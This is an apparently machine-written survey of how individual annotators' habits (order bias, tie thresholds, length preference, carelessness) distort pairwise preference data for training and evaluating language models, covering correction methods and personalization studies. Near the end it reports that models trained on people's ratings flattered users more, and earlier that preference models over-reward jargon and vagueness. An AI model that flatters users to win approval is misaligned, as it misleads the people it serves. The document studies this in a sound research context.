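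Annotators still have personal habits when they make comparisons. Among 15 experts, the share of comparisons in which an expert chose painting A ranged from 52.8% to 70.0%, and the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Experts with no order bias would choose A at most about half the time if paintings were assigned to sides at random. The higher rates suggest order bias but don't measure it, because stronger paintings may have appeared more often as A. Experts who called more ties agreed less with the consensus.

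### A choice model with four habits

Four habits survive the subtraction: order bias, the tie threshold, a personal taste for features such as length or format, and unreliability. The Rao–Kupper tie model can include all of them. For annotator k, the perceived advantage of answer A is

u = s_k·(r_A − r_B) + w_k·(x_A − x_B) + b_k·o

and the probabilities of the replies are

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u − α_k)))

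P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(u + α_k))

with the remainder going to a tie. The terms are:

- s_k is the annotator's sensitivity to quality. At 1 the annotator is as reliable as the average, at 0 the choice has nothing to do with quality, and below 0 the annotator tends to pick the worse answer.
- w_k is the personal weight on a feature x, such as length in hundreds of words. A negative weight means that the annotator likes shorter answers more than other people do.
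- b_k is the order bias, and o is 1 if A comes first and −1 if B does.
- α_k is the tie threshold.

If s_k is 1 and the other three parameters are zero, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The table shows how each habit changes the replies when 60% of people prefer A, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.405.

| Annotator | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special habits | 60.0% | 0% | 40.0% |
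| Order bias of 0.5, A shown first | 71.2% | 0% | 28.8% |
| Tie threshold of 0.5 | 47.6% | 23.6% | 28.8% |
| Weight of −0.6 per 100 words, A 100 words longer | 45.1% | 0% | 54.9% |
| Sensitivity of 0.3 | 53.0% | 0% | 47.0% |

The first three habits matter most on close pairs. If A would normally win 95% of the time, the same order bias raises its share only to about 97%.

### Remedies during collection

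Market researchers have known since at least the 1960s that position affects product comparisons. A simple remedy is to randomize the order. In the example, A gets 71.2% of the votes instead of 60% when it is always shown first, and 47.6% when B is always shown first. Random order gives the average of the two, 59.4%.

This is slightly below 60% because the curve that turns score gaps into probabilities flattens towards the ends, so the bias lowers A's win rate when A is second slightly more than it raises it when A is first. With an order bias of 2 instead of 0.5, random order would give only 54.3%. Random order keeps the right winner but makes the lead look smaller. An evaluator who knows the order of each comparison can recover the 60% by averaging the log-odds instead of the percentages. The log-odds are 0.905 with A first and −0.095 with A second, and their average is 0.405, which corresponds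 to 60%. Half the difference between them is the order bias, 0.5.

Researchers can also randomize other parts of the interface. In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) had psychiatrists use sliders to rate possible answers to clinical questions. They randomized the order of the answers and the starting position of every slider.

Randomizing the order of the answers doesn't correct for an annotator's preference for long ones, because an answer's length is the same wherever it appears. Using several annotators per comparison and capping each person's share of the labels both help, since unusual preferences in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose the weight annotators place on length varies between them with a standard deviation of 1. If 100 annotators contribute equally, the average weight in the dataset has a standard deviation of 0.1. If one of them supplies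 40% of the labels, it is about 0.4, even if the other 99 split the rest equally. Assigning prompts to annotators at random also helps. If one annotator judges all the medical questions, nobody can separate that person's preferences from what makes a good medical answer.

Caps on the number of judgements per person vary widely. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, allowed 40 in a study of reading difficulty. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, allowed three in each of their studies on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. A cap of three keeps any one person's influence on the data small, but three judgements give almost no information about that person's habits, so the cap also rules out most of the statistical corrections below.

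Calibration, in which annotators study examples with agreed answers before they start, could bring their tie thresholds closer together. But in the painting study, average ratings still differed by more than a point after calibration. Training can also give all annotators the same new habit. For example, NVIDIA's researchers suspected that Scale AI had trained its annotators to give stronger judgements.

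Zhao and colleagues measured each expert's reliability by showing them 30 pairs a second time, at least ten comparisons later. Individual experts repeated their choices in 78.3% to 93.3% of cases, though with only 30 pairs each, some of that spread is probably luck. The researchers also looked for circular preferences, in which an expert prefers the first painting to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. These made up between 0.10% and 4.47% of triples, while random choices would produce 25%. The researchers reviewed the experts who deviated most from the group and kept them all.

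Showing an annotator the same pair twice to check consistency can miss order bias. Someone who always picks the left-hand answer is perfectly consistent if the repeat has the same layout, but contradicts every earlier choice if the answers switch sides. Repeating some pairs in the same layout and others with the sides switched would separate order bias from carelessness.

### Confusion matrices

Statistical methods try to estimate habits from labels that a builder already has. The oldest in wide use comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often individual doctors made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the true answers. For comparisons, their method could work like this:

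1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at whether the first or the second answer is better in each comparison.
2. For each annotator, calculate how often they said "first" and "second" when the guess was "first", and again when it was "second". These four shares are the annotator's confusion matrix.
3. Use all the matrices to calculate the probability that the first answer is better in each comparison.
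4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

A confusion matrix can distinguish order bias from carelessness. Suppose an order-biased annotator says "first" 90% of the time when the first answer is better and 50% of the time when the second is. A careless annotator is right 70% of the time in both cases. Both are right 70% of the time overall, but their votes should be weighted differently. A "second" from the order-biased annotator favors the second answer by five to one (50% against 10%), while a "first" favors the first answer by only 1.8 to one. Either vote from the careless annotator favors the chosen answer by 2.3 to one.

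The method can therefore overrule a majority. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, two of three annotators choose the first of two labels, yet the model gives that label a probability of only 11%. When the second label is right, these two annotators wrongly choose the first in 40% and 30% of cases. The third annotator, who chooses the second label, rarely misses the first when it is right. The first label is also rare, at 20% of items. In comparisons with random order, the two labels would be equally common because each position holds the better answer half the time. The first label's probability would then be 34%, so the second would still be more likely.

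Dawid and Skene's method makes two assumptions that suit preference data poorly. It assumes that every comparison has a true answer, and that an annotator makes mistakes at the same rate on close pairs as on obvious ones.

### Crowd-BT and its successors

Chen and colleagues dealt with the second problem by adding annotators to the Bradley–Terry model. Their method, Crowd-BT, gives each annotator a reliability η, the probability of agreeing with the true preference. If p is the Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B, then

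P(annotator picks A) = η·p + (1 − η)·(1 − p)

An annotator with η = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model. With η = 0.5, the formula always gives one half, so the annotator's votes have no effect on the scores. Below 0.5, each vote counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

Suppose that chatbot A should win 70% of comparisons with chatbot B, and two annotators judge 100 comparisons each. The first has η = 1 and picks A 70 times. The second has η = 0.75 and picks A 60 times, because 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 60. Pooling their votes gives A 65%. Crowd-BT instead asks what value of p would lead an annotator with η = 0.75 to pick A 60% of the time:

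p = (0.60 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.70

After the correction, both annotators' votes give an estimate of 70%. The correction also doubles the random error in the second estimate, so each of the second annotator's votes gets about a fifth of the weight of one from the first annotator. In practice, the method has to estimate η by comparing each annotator's choices with scores based on everyone's choices.

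In the study of reading difficulty, 624 people made 12,728 comparisons of 491 documents. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 67.0% when Chen and colleagues took a majority vote on each pair first. The gain is small, probably because most of the annotators were good. It was much larger in simulations with many bad annotators, where Crowd-BT reached 84.9% and the ordinary model 54.2% when average reliability was 0.5.

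Crowd-BT doesn't distinguish order bias from carelessness. Someone who usually picks the left-hand answer agrees with the truth about half the time, so the method gives their answers almost no weight. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) proposed factorBT to recover some of the information in those answers. In this model, an annotator judges on quality with some probability and otherwise reacts to irrelevant features, such as position or page design. Each annotator has a separate reaction to each feature.

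Bugakova and colleagues tested factorBT by adding simulated annotators who always chose the left-hand item. On the reading data, its accuracy held steady even with as many simulated annotators as real ones, while the other methods got worse. They also had workers from Yandex's own platform, who might recognize and favor Yandex's design, compare the first page of Google's search results with the fifth page of Yandex's. FactorBT correctly put Google ahead at every level of added left-hand bias. But when half of the simulated annotators always chose the left and half always chose Yandex, Crowd-BT was steadier than factorBT. Modeling a bias explicitly therefore does not guarantee a better result when several biases occur together.

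Newer methods often estimate sensitivity, s_k in the choice model, instead of η. An annotator with η = 0.75 gets a quarter of obvious pairs wrong, however large the gap, whereas one with a low but positive sensitivity makes mistakes mainly on close pairs. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* and *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) both allow for differences between annotators, and the latter compares several methods that give less weight to annotators whose choices look random.

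*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to Chatbot Arena by estimating the chatbots' scores and each voter's sensitivity together. It treated a negative sensitivity as a sign of an anomalous voter. Multiplying all the scores and sensitivities by −1 leaves the predictions unchanged, so the data alone don't determine which end of the ranking is the top. Without a rule to settle this, two of five runs ranked the chatbots in one direction and three in the other. Liu and colleagues fixed the direction by requiring the sensitivities to add up to one, which assumes that most people vote responsibly.

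The method's results on real votes were modest. Its prediction score, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.750 to 0.758, with an uncertainty of about 0.007 on each figure. It did better when the researchers corrupted some voters' records, for instance by reversing every win, and it identified those voters with a score of at least 90% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But a voter who reverses every choice is easier to detect than one who is careless on some evenings. Removing voters with low sensitivity is also risky, because low sensitivity means only that someone disagrees with the overall ranking, which can reflect an unusual taste.

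### Small expert panels

Lamparth and colleagues used a more cautious version for their mental-health dataset. Eight experts gave each of five answers a rating from 0 to 100, on 57 questions about triage and documentation. The researchers turned the ratings into comparisons, with the higher-rated answer as the winner and no comparison for equal ratings. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model with a sensitivity and an offset for each expert:

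P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(offset + sensitivity × (score of i − score of j))))

They regarded most differences between experts as legitimate, so they limited each expert's sensitivity to between 0.5 and 2 and offset to between −3 and 3, and penalized departures from a sensitivity of 1 and an offset of 0. As a result, no expert's judgments could be ignored or reversed. The final labels use only the scores, not the experts' sensitivities or offsets.

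As a check, the researchers looked at where their model ranked the answer that each question's author had thought best. It always placed that answer in the top three of five, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model sometimes ranked it lower. The researchers acknowledge that this is not an ideal test. The question writers and annotators also overlapped.

The offset is harder to interpret than the sensitivity. It has the same form as an order bias, but it measures order bias only if i is always the answer that the expert saw first. It cannot measure an expert's generosity, because that cancelled when the ratings were converted into comparisons.

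### BayesJudge

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in one method for people and AI judges. Each comparison has its own probabilities of A, B and a tie, based on Davidson's tie model. Each human annotator has a 3×3 confusion matrix for A, tie and B. Each AI judge has an order bias, which the method estimates by showing the judge every pair in both orders and comparing the log-odds, as in the earlier example. After each comparison, the method updates its estimates of the annotators and reports a probability for each outcome instead of a single winner.

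The human matrices refer to the answers rather than their positions on the screen, so they do not measure human order bias. Correcting that bias would require adding a term like the one for AI judges.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 artificial comparisons with two simulated people and two simulated AI judges. It estimated an order bias of 0.01 for the judge that had none and 1.40 for the biased one. Dropping the order term reduced the probability that the method assigned to new labels by about 41% on average, while dropping the human confusion matrices reduced it by only 3%. When the researchers replaced every tie with a random winner, the method could no longer estimate how often ties should occur, even after 1,000 comparisons. This supports giving annotators a tie button when researchers want to know how ambiguous the comparisons are.

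They then converted SummEval, a dataset of ratings of text summaries, to comparisons. It has labels from three experts and five crowdworkers, and they used GPT-4o-mini as the AI judge. The test was to predict one person's labels from everyone else's.

| Method | Accuracy on experts | Accuracy on crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 44.8% | 64.7% |
| BayesJudge, people only | 43.7% | 68.9% |
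| BayesJudge, AI judge only | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| BayesJudge, people and AI judge | 65.3% | 42.3% |

The large gain on experts comes mainly from adding GPT-4o-mini, whose judgements resemble the experts'. When all the annotators were people, modeling them individually improved on the majority vote by four points for crowdworkers but did slightly worse than the majority vote for experts. Adding GPT-4o-mini moved the estimates away from the crowdworkers, who had outnumbered the experts. The method's estimate of the right answer therefore depends on which annotators are included.

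BayesJudge's estimates were also less certain for comparisons on which people disagreed, with a correlation of 0.40. Some correlation is expected because the estimates use human votes.

### How much overlap each method needs

All of these methods compare annotators with one another, so the annotators' labels have to overlap in some way. Confusion matrices need at least three annotators. Suppose the order is random and there are no ties. Two annotators can give four combinations of replies, whose shares add up to one, so the data provide three independent numbers. But there are four unknowns, because each annotator has two error rates. With three annotators, the data provide seven independent numbers for six unknowns.

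Crowd-BT can work with less overlap between annotators, because they can judge the same items without judging the same pairs. In one simulation, Chen and colleagues spread 4,000 judgements over 100 items and 100 annotators. Crowd-BT was most accurate, at up to 95.5%, when each judgement was on a different pair. With 20 annotators on each of 200 pairs, its accuracy was at most 81.0%. It estimated the annotators' reliability well in both cases.

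| Method | What it estimates for each annotator | Overlap and number of judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | Confusion matrix | At least three annotators on the same comparisons |
| Crowd-BT | Reliability | Same items in different pairs; about 40 judgements each in tests |
| FactorBT | Reliability and reactions to features | As for Crowd-BT, but 40 judgements each gave only rough estimates of reactions |
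| am-ELO | Sensitivity | Same chatbots; at least 50 votes each |
| Mental-health model | Sensitivity and offset | Eight experts, with an average of 11.5 annotations per question |
| BayesJudge | Confusion matrix, or order bias for AI judges | Many labels per person on shared comparisons; both orders for AI judges |

These requirements are easier to meet in evaluation than in training. A leaderboard compares the same few chatbots thousands of times. In a training set, each answer usually appears in only one pair, so two annotators share answers only if they judge the same pair. The dataset's builder then needs several annotators per pair, or a preference model that can relate similar answers.

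Even on a leaderboard, most people vote too rarely for their individual biases to be estimated. Liu and colleagues started with 33,000 votes from about 13,000 internet addresses. Only 42 voters cast at least 50 votes each, and together they cast 4,321, or 13% of the total. Anyone who plans to correct for individual biases should recruit a moderate number of annotators and give each of them a few hundred comparisons, many of which other annotators also judge.

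### Biases that most annotators share

Using more annotators reduces the effect of unusual habits but not of common ones. If the weight annotators give to length averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 25 annotators will be about 0.5, with a standard error of 0.1. With 2,500 annotators, the standard error would fall to 0.01, but the average would still be about 0.5 because the annotators share a preference for length.

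The choice model shows why no calculation on the labels can remove a shared bias toward a property of the answers, such as length. Adding c·x to every answer's score, where x is its length, and subtracting c·s_k from each annotator k's weight on length leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The data can therefore show that one annotator likes long answers more than another does, but not whether the group as a whole likes them too much. Swapping the order of the answers can reveal order bias even if every annotator has it, because position is not a property of the answer.

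Methods that reward agreement can make a shared bias worse. Suppose four of five annotators always pick the longer answer, the fifth always picks the better one, and the longer answer is better half the time. The fifth annotator agrees with the majority in half of the comparisons, so Crowd-BT would estimate their reliability at about 0.5 and give almost no weight to the only person who judges quality. Passonneau and Carpenter similarly note that agreement statistics overstate accuracy when annotators err in the same direction. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, Crowd-BT's accuracy fell to 10.9% when average reliability was one third. It rose to 89.7% when they set each annotator's starting reliability from five comparisons with known answers, the kind of outside information needed to correct a majority.

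Preference models can also magnify small tendencies in their training labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features: length, structure such as lists, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. In 2,500 training examples from the Skywork collection, annotators chose a structured answer over an unstructured one 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon over one without it 54.4% of the time.

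To see what models trained on this collection had learned, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite each result without it, so that both versions had been through the same process. Three people judged each of 100 such pairs per feature. On average, the choices of preference models and AI judges differed from the human majority in 39.4% of cases. People were slightly less likely to choose the answer with more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong preference model was more likely to choose it (+0.36).

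The preference models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon and vagueness. They strongly favored structured answers, but so did the people who judged the same pairs. For sycophancy, people chose the flattering answer about half the time. A majority vote of three people is unstable when opinion is that evenly divided, so even a good model would often disagree with it.

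To reduce the bias, the researchers added training examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature loses. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. After further training on these pairs and some ordinary ones, the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while their RewardBench scores hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, because the original models had not favored those two features more than people did.

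This overcorrection happens because the feature appears only in losing answers, so the model learns to penalize it instead of ignoring it. A more neutral version would add the feature to the winner in half of the new pairs and to the loser in the other half. Either way, the builder has to identify the bias in advance and measure how people respond to it in controlled pairs, because nobody can tell from the original labels how strong the preference should be.

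## When a difference between annotators is a bias and when it is a preference

Whether an annotator's habit is a bias depends on what the labels should measure. For example, an annotator might nearly always pick the shorter answer. Many of those choices are errors if the guidelines tell annotators to reward completeness, but they are valid data if the project wants to know what people like.

### Written standards and personal taste

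Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named the two kinds of project in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In *prescriptive* annotation, annotators apply one view set out in the builder's guidelines, while in *descriptive* annotation they report their own views. A social media company that needs a model to enforce its content policy wants prescriptive labels, and a researcher who studies what people find hateful wants descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues think that either approach can be right, but that the labels in many datasets neither follow one view consistently nor record people's views in a way that anyone can interpret.

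To show the difference, they asked three groups of 20 people to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply criteria for hate speech, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

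The kappa of 0.20 implies that chance would produce about 67% agreement, so the first group did little better than chance. The third group is the most relevant to preference data. Its members had a definition to apply, yet agreed no more than people who gave their own opinions. A project that asks for "the more helpful answer" and defines "helpful" in one sentence will probably collect personal tastes too, whatever its builder intended.

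When annotators disagree in a prescriptive project, either one of them misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear. The builder can correct the label or rewrite the rule, but deleting the comparison does neither. In a descriptive project, disagreement may be what the builder set out to measure, so deleting it would defeat the purpose. Similarly, an abstention such as "I cannot judge" points to a gap in the guidelines or in the annotator's knowledge when the project is prescriptive, but it can be a complete answer in a descriptive survey of taste.

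Both approaches have practical problems. No set of guidelines covers every case, so annotators fill the gaps with their own judgement. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on, so nobody can tell whether two of them disagreed about the rule or the text. For descriptive projects, Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion takes dozens of annotators per item, if not hundreds, while preference datasets typically have between one and five.

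*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on annotator disagreement and traces it to the data, the task and the annotators. It also separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. This distinction helps in deciding what to model, but a systematic difference isn't always a preference. It can also come from order bias or a misunderstanding of the instructions.

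### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether annotators' responses are preferences at all. They divide responses into four kinds and propose ways to recognize each. The shares in the table come from 44 cases in which one person gave clearly different ratings to the same response.

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | How to recognize it | Share of the 44 cases | Suggested treatment |
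|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | The rating changes when the same item comes up again | 25 (57%) | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stands out | The rating changes when the wording does | 14 (32%) | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Inattention or a confusing task | The rating changes with the order, or an obvious failure scores well | 4 (9%) | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
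| Genuine preference | A real view, which may still be unsettled | The rating survives these checks | 1 (2%) | Train on it |

They also suggest checking whether someone takes a coherent position across several items that involve the same value.

The 44 cases come from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and rated the responses with a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. One person said "Hello", the chatbot replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the person rated this exchange 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude because they can't think of any preference that would explain it. Another person gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers call this a constructed preference, since the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. A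 third person gave 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt, and the researchers attribute the difference to careless reading.

The 57% does not estimate how many responses in PRISM are non-attitudes, because the researchers selected only cases with a gap of at least 15 points, which excluded people who rated consistently. They also classified the cases by judging whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. That rule led almost directly to all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar small talk being classified as non-attitudes.

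The cases may not show change over time either. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM participants rated two responses from the same model at once (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, in the follow-up study *PRISM-X*). The model could easily produce the same short text twice, and the participant would then have rated both copies on one screen. Four of nine published examples, including "Hello", contain a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, some of these scores may come from sliders that nobody moved.

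Ghafouri and colleagues' broader estimates rely on software that finds prompts with similar meanings. In PRISM, ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of the 683 pairs that the software matched closely (20%). In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, the figure was 240 of 673 (36%). But the software's matches were loose. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers decided that four of them differed in ways that should affect the rating. In one of those pairs, one prompt asks how to win the trust of children under 12 and the other asks how to win the trust of teenagers.

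The other three pairs are a better test, and on these 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for a plan to do much the same. Even here the wording may have carried some meaning, because annotators as a group rated the second request 15 points lower.

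### What happens when the inconsistent annotators leave

Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms annotators into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. The more consistent half rated content 13.2 points more harmful on average. The researchers also drew five annotators at a time and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the result for 18.6% of prompts.

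Removing unreliable annotators can therefore shift a dataset's harm ratings, as well as change how noisy they are. If the consistent and inconsistent halves of the annotators supplied equal numbers of ratings, dropping the inconsistent half would raise the average rating by about 6.6 points. A builder who treats this as routine cleaning would end up with a stricter standard without having chosen it.

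It is less clear that the consistent half was more reliable. For this analysis, the researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, rather than using repeated items. They then measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. Suppose a theme contains five prompts that run from mild to severe. An annotator who rates them all 90 looks perfectly consistent, while one who rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 looks inconsistent but may be the only one of the two paying attention to severity. Some "consistent" annotators may have rated everything in a serious theme as very harmful, which could also help explain why the group gave higher ratings.

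According to an appendix, the majority label changed for 17 prompts when only the consistent half of the annotators voted, and for 11 when only the inconsistent half did. Majority votes of five people are unstable on close questions, so some labels would flip with any change of annotators, and removing a random half of the annotators would show how many.

The study also does not show that filtering improves a preference model, which Ghafouri and colleagues call an open question. Their data are ratings, not pairwise choices. Someone who rates two answers 90 and 70 on Monday and 70 and 50 on Friday has lowered both ratings by 20 points but still prefers the same answer.

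The paper records several objections. One is that richer noise models, such as those with separate parameters for each annotator, could absorb the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the four kinds of response need different treatments, and that treating them all as noise hides the difference between a response that contains no information about a person's values and one that is informative as long as the framing stays the same. Another objection is that inconsistency averages out over many judgements. They reply that only random errors average out, and the errors they found leaned towards lower harm ratings.

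Even random answers do not average out completely, however many annotators there are, because guessing pulls the result towards an even split. A noise model can correct this given the number of annotators who are guessing, which repeated items help to estimate. The objection about noise models is therefore stronger for pairwise data than the paper allows, as long as the errors are random.

### What repeated items can and cannot distinguish

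Repeated items show how much disagreement to expect from inconsistency alone. Xu and Jurgens cite research on four language tasks in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time. If two such people had identical tastes and chose between two answers, they would contradict each other 25% of the time as well. Let r be the rate at which people contradict themselves, and D the rate at which they contradict one another. If errors are independent and equally likely on every comparison, the share of comparisons on which their settled preferences differ is

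d = (D − r) / (1 − 2r)

With r = 25% and D = 40%, d is 30%. Most of the disagreement in this example reflects settled differences, but a builder who treated all 40% as taste would overstate those differences by a third.

The calculation does not show whether a consistent difference between annotators is a bias or a preference, because someone who has misread the instructions will probably misread them the same way next week.

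| Reason for the annotator's choice | Same choice on a repeat? | What else would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | Usually | Asking for a reason |
| An unusual reading of the instructions | Usually | Asking which rule the annotator applied |
| Order bias | Yes in the same layout, often not with the sides switched | Switching the sides |
| Carelessness | Often not | Questions with obvious answers, response times |
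| No opinion | Often not | An "I do not know" button |
| No visible difference between the answers | Often not | A tie button |

Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about the word "helpful". One annotator may take it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both could pass every consistency test and still be answering different questions. Interviewing a few annotators would be more likely to reveal the problem than having them judge the same pairs again.

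People's general views on how an AI should behave can also be more stable than their judgments of particular chatbots. In PRISM-X, 530 of the original PRISM participants returned after two years and reread what they had written about how an AI should behave. Of these, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But when they rated and then ranked the same four chatbots in one sitting, they ranked their top-rated chatbot first only 68.8% of the time.

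### Correct, average or model

If annotators do differ in a stable way, a builder can correct the differences, average over them, or model each person or group separately.

Correction makes sense when the difference has nothing to do with what the labels should measure. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for the way people use a rating scale. The method takes a preference model's score and predicts each person's rating as

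rating = slope × score + offset

A generous rater has a high offset, and one who uses only the middle of the scale has a low slope. Most raters give too few ratings to estimate either one well, so the method pulls each estimate towards the average for all raters. The weight on a rater's own estimate is τ² / (τ² + V), where τ² measures how much raters really differ and V measures the uncertainty of that rater's estimate. The weight is one half when V equals τ² and falls to a quarter when V is three times τ².

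In PRISM, this correction reduced the typical error in predicting a rating from 25.5 to 23.3 points, or 8.6%, and in PluriHarms it reduced the error by 9.7%. The accuracy of predicting which of two responses a person preferred stayed at 68.3%, because a positive slope and an offset cannot change the order of two scores. Part of the improvement in predicting ratings appeared even when Raj scrambled the preference model's scores, so some of it comes from learning how generous each person is.

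Averaging suits a product that must behave the same way for everyone, but the result depends on who the annotators are. Suppose 60% of users like short answers and 40% like long ones, and each user follows their own preference in 90% of comparisons. A single model that always prefers the short answer will match 58% of users' choices. If the builder happens to recruit a group of annotators in which 60% like long answers, the model will learn the opposite rule and match only 42% of users' choices. Xu and Jurgens call the decision to merge annotators a normative one, because it settles whose view counts.

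A separate model for each person could match 90% in the same example. Models for groups need less data per person, but they rely on members of a group having similar preferences. Demographic groups sometimes rate differently on average, yet Raj found that age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English explained very little about how individuals used the scale. Only the relationship between gender and the offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it accounted for 1.8% of the variation.

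### Personalized models on real data

Modelling individuals could in theory bring large gains, but recent tests on real people have found only small ones. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) presents a preference model with a part that everyone shares and an adjustment for each user. Switching off the adjustments shows what they contribute.

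They tested it on Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons from five countries, using 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each. The model predicted new choices about three percentage points better than the general preference model it started from, which was right 64% of the time. All of that gain came from the shared part. Switching off the personal adjustments changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and even users with more than 250 comparisons gained nothing from them. For new users with only five comparisons, the adjustments lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. They also showed no reliable benefit on PRISM, which has far less data per person.

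A method that can't find personal preferences would give the same result, so Eldagla and colleagues also tested it on artificial users with known, conflicting tastes. A single shared model was right about these users 52% of the time, while personal models were right 91% of the time. When they planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can detect strong differences, although it often failed to match even artificial users to their own tastes. It could still miss real preferences that are weaker or that its fixed representation of the text does not capture.

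The same study found a formatting flaw in the code for LoRe, an earlier personalization method. The code stored the chosen response as plain text and the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation. After Eldagla and colleagues fixed this, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%.

PRISM-X tested personalization with returning participants. Kirk and colleagues used the participants' old ratings to train one model that adapted to each person and another on everyone's pooled ratings. In a blind comparison, the participants then judged these against an untuned model and a model given a written description of the user.

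| Model | Share of first responses chosen as best |
|---|---|
| Trained to adapt to the individual | 31.8% |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% |
| Untuned | 22.0% |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement came from training on people's ratings, whether pooled or individual. The individual model's lead over the pooled one was of borderline statistical significance, and after longer conversations people rated it only 1.5 points higher out of 100. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a pooled model may already personalize to some extent, because people with different concerns ask different questions.

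The poor result for written descriptions is similar to one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where knowing more about someone did not reliably produce an answer they liked better. Participants compared answers that used their personal details with answers that did not. When the model had ordinary instructions, they preferred the personal answer 38.7% of the time and the other answer 41.9%. When the instructions encouraged the model to use personal details wherever possible, they preferred the personal answer 34.6% of the time and the other answer 49.3%.

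Individual preferences may still matter. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that preference models trained on human ratings of personalized answers had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings, and suggests that models for individual users may be necessary. The other tests make it doubtful that adding a few parameters per user will be enough. A fair test of a personal model would compare it with a pooled model trained on the same data, because a comparison with an untuned model would count gains from the pooled ratings as gains from personalization.

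A model can also learn a preference accurately and still be a poor guide. The two PRISM-X models trained on people's ratings flattered users more and acted more like a friend than the other models did. Participants rated responses with those traits higher, even after Kirk and colleagues controlled for response length. In a descriptive dataset, those ratings correctly record what people liked at the time. A developer who does not want a flattering chatbot needs a written standard against flattery, and an annotator who rewards flattery under that standard is making an error.
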